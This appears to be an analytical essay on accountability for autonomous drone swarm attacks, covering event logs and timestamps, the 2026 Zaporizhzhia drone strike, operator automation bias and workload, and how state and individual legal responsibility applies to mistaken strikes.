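Under Gubrud and Altmann's proposal, the console's timestamp for the command must be earlier than the weapon's timestamp for the attack. Suppose drone 5 dives at 09:16:00 without approval, and the startled operator presses the key two seconds later. If the console's clock is three seconds slow, it records 09:15:59, and she appears to have approved the attack before it began. If the clock is three seconds fast, an approval given one second before the dive appears to have come two seconds after it.

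In the table of the bus attack, the approval came 95 seconds before the dive, so clock errors of a few seconds wouldn't change the order. When events are closer together, drones could set their clocks by satellite signals, though an enemy can jam or falsify them.

Designers can also establish the order of events without relying on clocks. Drone 5 could include the approval's hash in the log entry that starts its dive. The hash is computed from the approval's contents, so drone 5 couldn't have obtained it before the approval existed. This shows that the dive followed the approval only if the software must write the entry before starting the dive. Investigators can also find clock errors by comparing message times. If drone 5's log says it received a position two seconds before drone 2's log says it was sent, at least one of their clocks is wrong.

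Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their system accepts observations with out-of-date timestamps, so it could record a genuine, signed, hour-old sighting of a launcher as the reason for a new action.

Drone 5 also destroys its log when it explodes, and jamming may prevent it from sending a copy. If the last available entry is from 09:15:33, an investigator can't tell from the chain whether the enemy jammed the link, the drone broke down or someone deleted the later entries. Other drones in the group can bring their logs back if they survive, or leave evidence on the ground if they fail to explode. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly without a link under jamming, nobody can verify what they saw or targeted, even after the strike. That may be true of a drone that has blown up, but it is too sweeping for a group.

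### Orderly logs with the wrong answer

A complete log can still be inaccurate if the drones' data has been slowly distorted, as Oktenli warns. For example, false satellite signals might shift the drones' calculated positions by a few metres a day until a road to a hospital appears on their maps as the road to the quarry. Every drone would then report that an ambulance on the hospital road was inside the approved area, and nothing in the five logs would look wrong.

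Oktenli therefore treats the integrity of the inputs and the integrity of the log as separate obligations. Investigators would have to compare the drones' records with something the enemy couldn't have altered in the same way, such as satellite photographs or a resident's video. The drones should also keep their original pictures. Investigators can't tell from a score of 0.86 that the landscape is wrong, but someone who knows the area might recognise the hospital in the background of a picture.

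Investigators may also be unable to explain why the software gave the bus a score of 0.86. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists this among the risks of AI targeting systems, which are hard for their operators to understand or audit. If investigators have the picture and the same version of the software, they can run the software on the picture again and check whether the score is the same. They can then edit the picture, covering the bus's windows or changing the shadows, and see how the score changes. These tests may show which features affect the score, but not necessarily how the software combined them.

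This makes it hard to meet Oktenli's demand that the record include what led to each finding. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), the methods for interpreting such software don't yet produce conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. If the log lists "long chassis, eight wheels" as what drone 5 reacted to, that entry might be a plausible guess by another program.

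The operator's approval and the picture she saw are enough to establish, without that explanation, whether she approved an attack on the bus. Investigators need the explanation more when they ask whether the designers should have foreseen the mistake.

### What wreckage revealed in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. No Russian log of the attack is public, but The New York Times reported in August that one drone had flown and selected its target without an operator. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage of that drone, a Molniya, and others of the same type.

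The drones had cameras but no antennas to communicate with an operator. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer from the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the investigators could see the terrain images the drone used to stay on course, and code that they said showed which kinds of target it could recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose something to hit, such as a propane tank.

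The missing antennas are the best evidence that nobody confirmed the final target. Kallenborn had written the year before that a drone apparently unable to receive remote commands would be strong evidence of autonomous operation. The Nvidia computer is weaker evidence, because a person can still choose the targets of a drone with an AI chip.

There is better evidence of how the drones worked than of what this one did in its last seconds. The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, reports that it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded short of its target. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* reports that it hit the station. If The Insider is right, the three people died because the drone crashed on its way to a target, rather than because its software had selected them or the spot where they were sheltering. A log of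 the drone's pictures and scores could show whether it had recognised a propane tank.

Semafor reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but according to Meduza, they had also selected the petrol station. That choice was narrower than permission to attack any fuel tank in the city, although nobody approved the particular tank.

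The six drones, like the ten near Chasiv Yar, may not have been a group, because they probably couldn't compare readings without radio signals.

Ukraine, which holds the wreckage, is also an interested party because it is at war with Russia. The reporters saw two unexploded drones and photographed the computer inside each, which is some independent support. The wreck of the drone that killed the civilians doesn't appear in the article. Help Net Security calls for international rules that would give someone the authority and forensic capability to investigate such incidents. Those investigators could examine the wreck and its code for themselves.

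Investigators might have less data to work with after future attacks. Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves to keep it secret. Even with the unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia, investigators have not publicly shown who chose the petrol station or what that person knew about the people there. Russian mission plans and orders are more likely to contain that information, if anyone kept them.

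## Does the person who approves really decide?

Suppose the five drones mistake a crane lorry for a launcher, and the operator approves the attack 25 seconds after the request reaches her. Investigators can recover the picture, the scores and her signature, but these don't show whether she spent the 25 seconds examining the picture or dealing with another request.

An operator may exercise little judgment when approving an attack, for several reasons. She may receive more requests than she can examine, or have too little time for each. Her only information may come from the drones. She may also be unable to refuse in practice, for example because her commander questions every refusal but never an approval. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that operators may keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. This warning comes from a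 review of literature on drone swarms, mainly in disaster response, so it is an argument rather than a measurement.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, as they would by approving the attack on the crane lorry. It also leads to errors of omission, in which they miss something because the system didn't flag it, such as people beside a real launcher. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice.

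### How many requests can one operator judge?

Suppose each drone sends a request every 20 minutes on average, and the operator needs 25 seconds to judge it. Each drone then takes up 75 seconds of her time per hour, so 48 drones take up the whole hour. Researchers call such a limit "fan-out". According to *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on displays for drone fleets, they estimate it from activity time (here 20 minutes) and interaction time (25 seconds).

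She would fall behind well before 48 drones, because some requests arrive while she is still judging others. If they arrive at random, the average wait before she can start on a new one is:

W = ρs ÷ 2(1 − ρ)

Here s is the 25 seconds she needs, and ρ is the share of her time that the requests take up.

| Drones | Requests an hour | Share of her time | Average wait | Time for each if she must answer all |
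|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10% | 1 second | 240 seconds |
| 20 | 60 | 42% | 9 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 40 | 120 | 83% | 63 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 48 | 144 | 100% | Keeps growing | 25 seconds |
| 100 | 300 | 208% | Keeps growing | 12 seconds |

When one person handles requests from 40 drones, a launcher driving at 54 km/h covers almost a kilometre before she looks at the request to attack it. Real requests would probably come in bursts, because a convoy contains several vehicles, and the waits would then be longer.

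Acting in groups can reduce the number of requests the operator must review. If 100 drones form 20 groups of five, and each group sends three joint requests an hour, she receives only 60. But she then relies on the drones to recognise when five sightings are of the same vehicle.

The limit also depends on what she was doing a moment earlier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the volunteers had to name its colour and rate their workload. Accuracy changed little when the number of drones rose or fell by two between clips, but it was lower after an increase of eight than after no change. The volunteers also tended to rate their workload higher after a small reduction than after no change. An operator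 who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones might therefore do worse than the table suggests. However, the volunteers approved no attacks, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring.

### Reports of volume from Ukraine and Gaza

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that the volume and speed of targeting in Ukraine are eroding human review. Its main example is Avengers, a Ukrainian system that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in images from drones and other cameras. People still validate the targets, and Ukrainian officials say the system filters information for human judgment but does not replace that judgment. The piece asks when exhausted analysts will begin to "rubber-stamp" the system's findings.

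Twelve thousand cases a week is about one every 50 seconds, day and night. At 25 seconds each, checking them all would take 83 hours, or about two people working 40-hour weeks. At five minutes each, it would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people. The volume alone therefore doesn't show that review has become a formality, because that depends on how many people share the work and how carefully they check.

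The Cipher Brief also says rubber-stamping has already occurred in Gaza. Early reports claimed Israeli operators had only seconds to review targets proposed by Lavender, a system that searches databases of suspected combatants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) considers those reports probably incorrect. Citing later reporting, it says the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, humans made much of the decision when they set a threshold for many targets at once.

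Kahn and colleagues also report that a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed 20 people, while the earlier cell had needed more than 2,000. Most of the people no longer needed may have done routine work, but some could also have noticed mistakes.

### One person with a hundred robots

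The strongest evidence that one person can supervise a large group comes from American military field exercises. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied commanders who each directed both ground and aerial robots. According to Oregon State University, a commander selected a prepared "play" and adjusted it slightly. Commanders reported their workload every ten minutes, and in the final exercise, with more than 100 vehicles, the researchers also used physiological sensors.

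IEEE Spectrum reports that commanders were overloaded only 3% of the time in one demanding urban exercise. Adams, quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, said that the commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and that they still completed their missions.

When a person has to approve attacks, the timing of the overload matters more than the average. Three per cent of a three-hour mission is about five minutes, and the robots could find most of their targets in that time. Selecting a play is also closer to approving a mission than to confirming a target, so the exercises didn't test how many proposed attacks one person can judge.

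The figure of one person also depends on who counts as part of the team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the same research programme, which divided the work among five roles, including an operator who turned the mission plan into tactics and an engineer who monitored the robots and their communications.

### The Responsibility Quantification model

Even an operator with plenty of time may add little to what the machine has already determined. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure her contribution. They start with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

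H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the outcome, attack or no attack, and p(z) is the probability of each. If the two are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If the outcome is certain, it is 0. Let Y be the machine's classification of the object. The human share of causal responsibility is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once we know the classification. In the general formula, Y also includes everything else the machine has sensed, analysed and selected.

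Suppose the drones classify half of all vehicles as launchers, and the operator can overrule either classification. If she always follows the drones, we can predict the outcome exactly from their classification, and her share is 0. If she overrules one in 100 classifications of each kind, her share is 8%. If she overrules one in ten, it is 47%.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon that detects every object in an area and classifies each as a target or as "noise", meaning something that only resembles a target. In their main example, 20% of the objects are targets. The operator observes a different property of the object than the machine measures, combines her observation with the machine's classification, and always makes the final decision.

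The result depends on the sensitivity of the operator and of the machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from noise. Sensitivity is the distance between the average readings for targets and for noise, in standard deviations. With a threshold halfway between the averages, an observer with a sensitivity of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2 about 84%. Once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, her share falls below 20%. At more than three times, it is close to zero. The operator in this example is free to refuse any attack, but a rational operator who knows how good the machine is will seldom refuse one.

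When the operator and the machine are equally sensitive, her share is 40–60% if both are good at the task and 60–80% if both are poor at it. Her share also rises if she weighs the consequences differently from the designers. Even when the machine is three times as sensitive as she is, her share can reach 40–50% if her threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. An operator who is much more worried about killing civilians than the designers were may therefore contribute a good deal.

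Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They find that a person who must approve an action and one who can only veto it may have the same share in determining the outcome. But their model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover an operator who cannot respond before the attack goes ahead.

The measure shows how much the outcome depends on the operator, but not how well she judges. If she ignored the drones and decided by tossing a coin, her share would be 100%. The share is also an average over many possible attacks. An operator with a share of 8% may have decided the attack under investigation entirely by herself, so an inquiry can't use the figure to divide the blame for that attack.

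The weapon example is a best case because Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is perfectly rational, knows the machine's abilities and has information of her own. In the road example, she sees only drone 1's picture. If the software has already used everything she can find in it, her share will be even lower.

Some would argue that the person approving should have only a small share in the decision when the machine is better. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that a person working with an automated aid usually performs somewhere between the person alone and the aid alone, so overruling better software will often make matters worse. This is a good argument if the only question is whether the vehicle is a launcher. But she may also have to consider whether children are nearby, which a launcher detector doesn't assess.

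### Experiments on following a machine's advice

The most alarming results come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot then gave its own answer, and participants could change theirs before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers would be random.

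When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3% of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3% in an online experiment with 423. In the laboratory, 72.1% of their initial answers were correct, but only 53.8% of their final answers were when the robot disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. A plain machine that showed its answers in a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanoid robot with facial expressions, so an ordinary console would probably not protect an operator from this influence.

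However, the participants couldn't check because the symbol had disappeared. The online participants rated the robots as more capable than themselves, so it wasn't foolish to defer to the robots. The participants were students and online volunteers, and Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble military target identification. We can't infer from the experiments how often trained operators with real evidence would defer in combat.

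In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task in which people could often check the advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received a recommendation, which they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was right.

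People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice in an estimated 20% of cases, compared with 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to follow a machine. These figures include changes after good advice as well as bad, so they don't measure how often people were wrong to change their answers. Participants also got only about half of the practice rounds right, so many had reason to welcome help. We can't tell from these figures how often an experienced operator would approve a wrongful attack.

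Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In easier rounds where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, whether or not the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. Counting only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

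The cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, about as often as the public (45.1%). Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the academy also selects its students, and the public took the survey three years earlier. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the cause. The cadets looked at still pictures and were not in danger, so the results don't show how they would perform in combat when sleep-deprived.

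People followed wrong advice much less often in this study than in Holbrook's experiments. One likely reason is that they could still see the features that identified the aircraft. The studies differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that an operator needs evidence she can check.

Expertise doesn't always protect people from accepting a machine's wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced readers from 79.7% to 19.8%, even though they had the complete image in front of them. Reading mammograms is different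 from combat, and no enemy was trying to deceive the radiologists, but weapon operators seem unlikely to do much better just because they are professionals.

People may be more sceptical about moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants often doubted that a robot understood right and wrong, and none of those it advised said they had followed it blindly. One called such a system "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. An operator with that attitude might reject a drone's assessment that an attack is justified, yet accept without question its identification of a vehicle as a launcher. What people say about their reasons may also differ from what they do under pressure.

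### Does agreement among the drones make people check less?

None of these experiments tested how people respond when several machines agree, but there is reason to expect that agreement would make an operator less careful. In Holbrook's experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 percentage points more confident, although the robot's agreement was random. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

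A strict composition rule could produce that kind of accuracy, because drones that err independently will seldom all mistake a civilian vehicle for a target. The operator might approve correct requests for months before she received a wrong one, and by then she would have good reason to expect it to be right.

Another reason follows from Douer and Meyer's model. If the drones err independently, averaging the scores of n equally good drones multiplies their sensitivity by √n. Five drones that are each as good as the operator are then √5, or about 2.24, times as sensitive as she is. At that ratio, her share is below 20%, and a rational operator would mostly follow the drones.

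If the drones tend to make the same errors, the multiplier falls to √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)), where r is the correlation between their errors. With five drones and a correlation of 0.5, it is only about 1.29, so she should give her own judgment much more weight. But her screen shows the same "all five agree" whether or not the errors are correlated. An operator who wrongly assumes that the drones are independent will trust them too much, even if she reasons perfectly. It could help if the screen also showed that all five use the same software and target library.

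### Does a second approver help?

Kahn and colleagues estimate an 8.3% error rate for cadets. At that rate, two approvers who err independently would both accept only 0.7% of mistaken requests, but they lose this advantage if both rely on the same misleading picture of the situation.

In the best-known experiment, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to report, and just as likely to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. Adding a second person who looks at the same display may therefore not reduce these errors.

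The crews in this study monitored aircraft systems together. The study did not test the procedure suggested earlier for the drones, in which two approvers use different evidence and answer separately. That procedure may work better because each approver would have less opportunity to rely on the other.

A second signature could even make both people less careful if each assumes that the other has checked. Making them answerable for the result doesn't reliably prevent this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots using airline-style automation and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who personally felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

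The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that were never there. An operator could therefore honestly tell an inquiry that she saw a missile tube on the lorry when the picture showed none. Investigators should compare her account with the picture she received.

### What could restore judgment?

Defenders of human confirmation can reply that these are faults in particular arrangements, which better training, displays and workloads could correct. The evidence for training is fairly good but incomplete. In the study by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Such training might help the operator reject the crane lorry, but not notice people the software had failed to flag. Training also can't help much if her orders are to trust the software. Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault would then lie with the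 senior officers who wrote the procedures.

Removing the software's advice altogether would also remove its benefit when it works properly. In an experiment described in *Automation*, people with a decision aid responded correctly to 88.67% of events when the aid worked properly, compared with 83.68% for people without one.

Another proposal, from Holbrook and colleagues, is to have the operator deliberate before she sees the machine's advice, or to show the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but its participants were planning healthy meals. In their own experiments, people committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Judging first is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the operator also has evidence to check. It would still help investigators, because the log could record her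 first judgment and any change she made after seeing the scores.

Displays can make that evidence easier to use. *FleetScape* describes how operators often have to combine separate camera feeds, data panels and flat maps in their heads, and proposes a mixed-reality model of the terrain instead. A clear picture of the crane lorry from the side might help more than a better view of the whole fleet.

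Reducing the load is, in theory, the most dependable remedy. If the operator spends a full minute on each request and no more than 40% of her time on all requests, she can serve eight drones at the rate assumed above. Software can also take over other tasks when she is busy. *SAHRTA* (2020) reports an experiment in which a system that adapted to people's workload lowered their estimated mental load when they had too much to do. Such a system would defeat the purpose of human confirmation if it took over the task of approving attacks.

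The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for human approval during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. It gives the example of Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception, and recommends reserving human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions. That seems reasonable for interceptors, whose targets usually have nobody on board. The case for taking the extra minute is much stronger on the road, where the vehicle may contain people and a launcher may stay hidden for an hour.

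A force could also test whether its operators are exercising judgment. During exercises, trainers could insert requests to attack crane lorries and buses, without telling the operators, and count how many they approved. This would reveal more than a high overall approval rate, because nearly all of the requests may have been correct. If an operator approved 30 out of 100 inserted requests, her commander would know that her approval was a weak safeguard. He would also have to repeat the test at the pace, and with the number of drones, that he planned to use in combat.

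## Who is legally responsible when a group attack goes wrong?

Suppose drone 5 destroys the bus and kills twelve passengers. Another state could claim that the state operating the drones broke international law, and a prosecutor could separately charge a person with a war crime. A state can owe compensation for the attack even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons is over how often that will happen.

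### What the state answers for

The Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, set out the rules for states. Under them, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001).

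Attribution is usually easy when armed forces carry out the attack. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ counts as the conduct of the state, and an army is an organ, so nobody has to work out which drone's reading was decisive. Article 7 extends this to organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If an army technician lowered the quorum from three to two without permission, the state would still be responsible for the result.

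Writers on autonomous weapons often rely on Article 8 instead of Article 4. Article 8 covers people outside the state who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on cyber weapons, argues that this makes the case needlessly hard. The International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua* that even financing and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning its operations were not enough to establish the necessary control. Article 4 does not require a lawyer to prove how closely an army controlled its own drones. Article 8 matters more for the private company that wrote the recognition software, but the army's decision to fly the drones is attributable to the state even if the company's work is not.

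Establishing a breach is harder. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law on how wars are fought, forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires attackers to take feasible precautions. States disagree about whether a mistaken attack breaks these rules. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), quotes the American position that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts and the resulting harm, including when a malfunction is the cause.

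On the American view, the state could reply that a software fault moved track number 17 from the launcher to the bus. The other side would then have to show that the state had failed to take a feasible precaution, such as having the approval expire when the drones lost sight of the vehicle. Some experts would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, though Bo and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute this standard.

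A state can also plead force majeure, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to comply. The plea fails if the state's own conduct contributed to the situation or if it had assumed the risk. An army that sends drones into an area where it expects enemy jamming has probably assumed that risk.

### What a person must have intended or known

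A war crime requires prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, even if nobody dies. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the attack must also cause death or injury, and the attacker must have acted "wilfully".

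Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the general standard of "intent and knowledge". A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it, or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. The table applies Bo and colleagues' comparison of the two treaties to the operator.

| What the operator thinks when she approves | Guilty under the Rome Statute? | Guilty under Additional Protocol I? |
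|---|---|---|
| "That is a bus, and I want to hit it" | Yes | Yes |
| "I want the launcher, but drone 5 is practically certain to hit the bus" | Yes | Yes |
| "That may well be a bus, but I'll take the risk" | Disputed; many scholars say no | Yes, according to the ICRC and several tribunals |
| "That is a launcher" (a careful person would have noticed the windows) | No | No |

Operators who approve too quickly or trust the software too much will mostly be in the last row. Some countries punish negligent war crimes, and in others an operator might face disciplinary measures. Even negligence may be hard to prove if a poorly designed screen kept her from noticing the risk.

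Failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, although it can help to prove intent. It is unclear whether an operator who sees the bus arrive and deliberately does nothing to stop drone 5 has committed a war crime, because the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions.

A commander who ordered the mission may be liable for the order. The leading case concerns Tihomir Blaškić, who commanded Bosnian Croat forces in central Bosnia in the 1990s. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*, trial judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) sentenced him to 45 years, holding that a commander is liable if he knows that an order carries a risk of crimes and accepts that risk. The ICTY's appeal judges rejected this standard in 2004 because some risk always exists,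 so every commander who issued an order would be liable. They ruled that the commander must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that someone will commit a crime in carrying out the order.

That test is difficult to apply to software with a known error rate. With the invented shared error from earlier, a group with a quorum of three accepts 1.06% of civilian vehicles as targets. If 100 civilian vehicles pass and the errors on different vehicles are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is 1 − 0.9894¹⁰⁰, or about 66%. A commander who had read the test results could say that an attack on any given vehicle was unlikely, while a prosecutor could say that an attack on some civilian vehicle was likely.

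The prosecutor would also have to show that the likely event was a crime, and a software error is not a crime. Charging the commander with launching an indiscriminate attack might be easier. Additional Protocol I makes such an attack a war crime if the commander knew that it would cause excessive civilian harm.

### When a commander should have known

Command responsibility is a separate basis for finding a commander guilty when he fails to prevent or punish crimes by his subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must prove that forces under his effective command and control committed a crime because he failed to control them properly. They must also prove that he knew of the crimes or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and that he failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures within his power.

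The ICTY's own statute used the phrase "had reason to know". Blaškić's trial judges had read this to include a commander who was ignorant through negligence. The appeal judges held instead that a commander is liable only if available information would have put him on notice of his subordinates' offences, so neglecting to seek such information is not enough.

Suppose the operator has been approving attacks all week without opening the pictures, knowing that some of the vehicles may be buses, in a country where such recklessness is a war crime. If a report about this is on her commander's desk, he may be liable under either standard. If no report exists because he never asked anyone to check the logs, he would probably escape liability under the *Blaškić* reading, but a prosecutor could argue under Article 28 that he should have checked.

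Malik and colleagues correctly warn that *Blaškić* does not support treating a commander's knowledge of what a weapon could do as knowledge of what it would do. However, they quote the judgment's remark that knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" is insufficient as though it concerned command responsibility, when it concerned ordering crimes. Their conclusion still stands, because the judges separately rejected the "should have known" reading. Malik and colleagues also accept that the argument remains open at the ICC, where the wording is broader.

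The broader wording helps less than it seems to, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime. Some scholars compare a commander's relationship with an autonomous weapon to his relationship with a soldier. Others, as Bo and colleagues report, reply that there must be an offence with which someone could be charged, and a machine cannot have the required intent. The second view is more convincing, and it fits the principle agreed at the UN talks that accountability cannot pass to machines. So if the operator honestly mistook the bus for a launcher, she committed no crime for which her commander could be held responsible under Article 28, even if he should have known that the software was unreliable.

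### The same bus under four designs

The table shows, for each design, what a court would need to find if the drones destroyed the bus. Under the unanimity and leader rules, nobody confirms the target, and the operator launches the drones on her commander's order.

| Design | Operator | Commander | Designer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | She knew it was a bus or, under some laws, accepted a serious risk that it was | He knew or should have known that she was committing crimes, and let her continue | He knowingly helped her to commit a crime | Its forces failed to verify the target or to check it again before impact |
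| Unanimity rule | She launched knowing that the drones would hit civilians | He ordered the launch knowing that all five made the same mistake | He hid the shared error in order to help someone commit a crime | It failed to test for shared errors |
| Leader rule | She launched knowing that the leader would pick out civilians | He knew that the leader was unreliable and sent the others to follow it | He set the leader up to help someone commit a crime | It let four drones follow one without a check |
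| Area authorisation | If she chose the limits, the same as for the commander | He set the limits knowing that civilian harm would be excessive | He knowingly helped the commander to commit a crime | It authorised an attack that was not directed at a specific military objective |

When an operator approves each target, her criminal liability depends on where the mistake occurred. If she saw a launcher and the track number later moved to the bus, she confirmed a lawful target and has committed no crime. If her display showed the bus, prosecutors have to prove that she recognised it, and her signature is weak evidence of that.

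When an attack under a unanimity rule goes wrong, it's possible that nobody knew of the danger, because testing each drone separately doesn't reveal the errors they share. A commander could cite the rule in his defence, since requiring five drones to agree sounds like a sensible precaution. The case against him would be much stronger if he had received joint test results showing that the drones tended to make the same errors.

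A leader rule gives investigators fewer settings to examine. In his Lieber Institute article, Oktenli says the question then becomes whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do once committed. That person may be easy to identify but innocent, and if the enemy deceived drone 1 in a way nobody could have foreseen, perhaps no one in the force is guilty.

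With area authorisation, the most important human decision is which limits to set. An officer who permits attacks on launchers on a closed military road at night takes a much smaller risk than one who permits attacks on "any long vehicle" along a bus route at noon. The law on such choices is unsettled. Additional Protocol I forbids treating separate military objectives as a single one, and Bo and colleagues ask whether programming a weapon to attack several separate targets without human authorisation breaks that rule.

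Designers will be hard to convict whichever of the four designs is used. Under the Rome Statute, someone who aids a crime must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The ICTY required only that the helper knew his acts assisted the crime and that they had a substantial effect on it. An engineer who knew the army meant to attack buses, but cared only about his salary, could therefore be guilty under the ICTY's test but not the Rome Statute's. Both tests also require that someone commit the crime he assists. If the engineer finished his work before the war began, prosecutors might also struggle to connect it to an armed conflict, as the law of war crimes requires.

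### Is there a responsibility gap?

*Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, makes the best-known argument for a responsibility gap. Sparrow argues that if a weapon chooses its own targets in ways its programmers and commander can neither predict nor control, it is unfair to blame them for its choices. Blaming the machine is no use either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow thinks a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be wrong.

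The argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning in combat. The five drones have a fixed threshold and a fixed library, so engineers can estimate how often they will be wrong even if nobody can predict which vehicle they will misidentify. An officer who sends them out with a known error rate is taking a known risk, and people can fairly hold him morally responsible if the risk was unreasonable. He will often not be criminally liable, though, because he neither wanted the deaths nor knew that they would occur.

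In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Brennan Deveraux (2026) argues that humans always control these weapons by designing them, giving them missions and deciding when and where to use them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the drones act by themselves. But a different person may have made each of those decisions, and Deveraux's argument does not establish which of them is to blame for the bus.

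Bo and colleagues identify four practical obstacles. States disagree about how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. Unpredictable weapons revive old disputes about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Many people take part in designing and using the weapon. Investigators may be unable to trace what happened, although digital logs could help.

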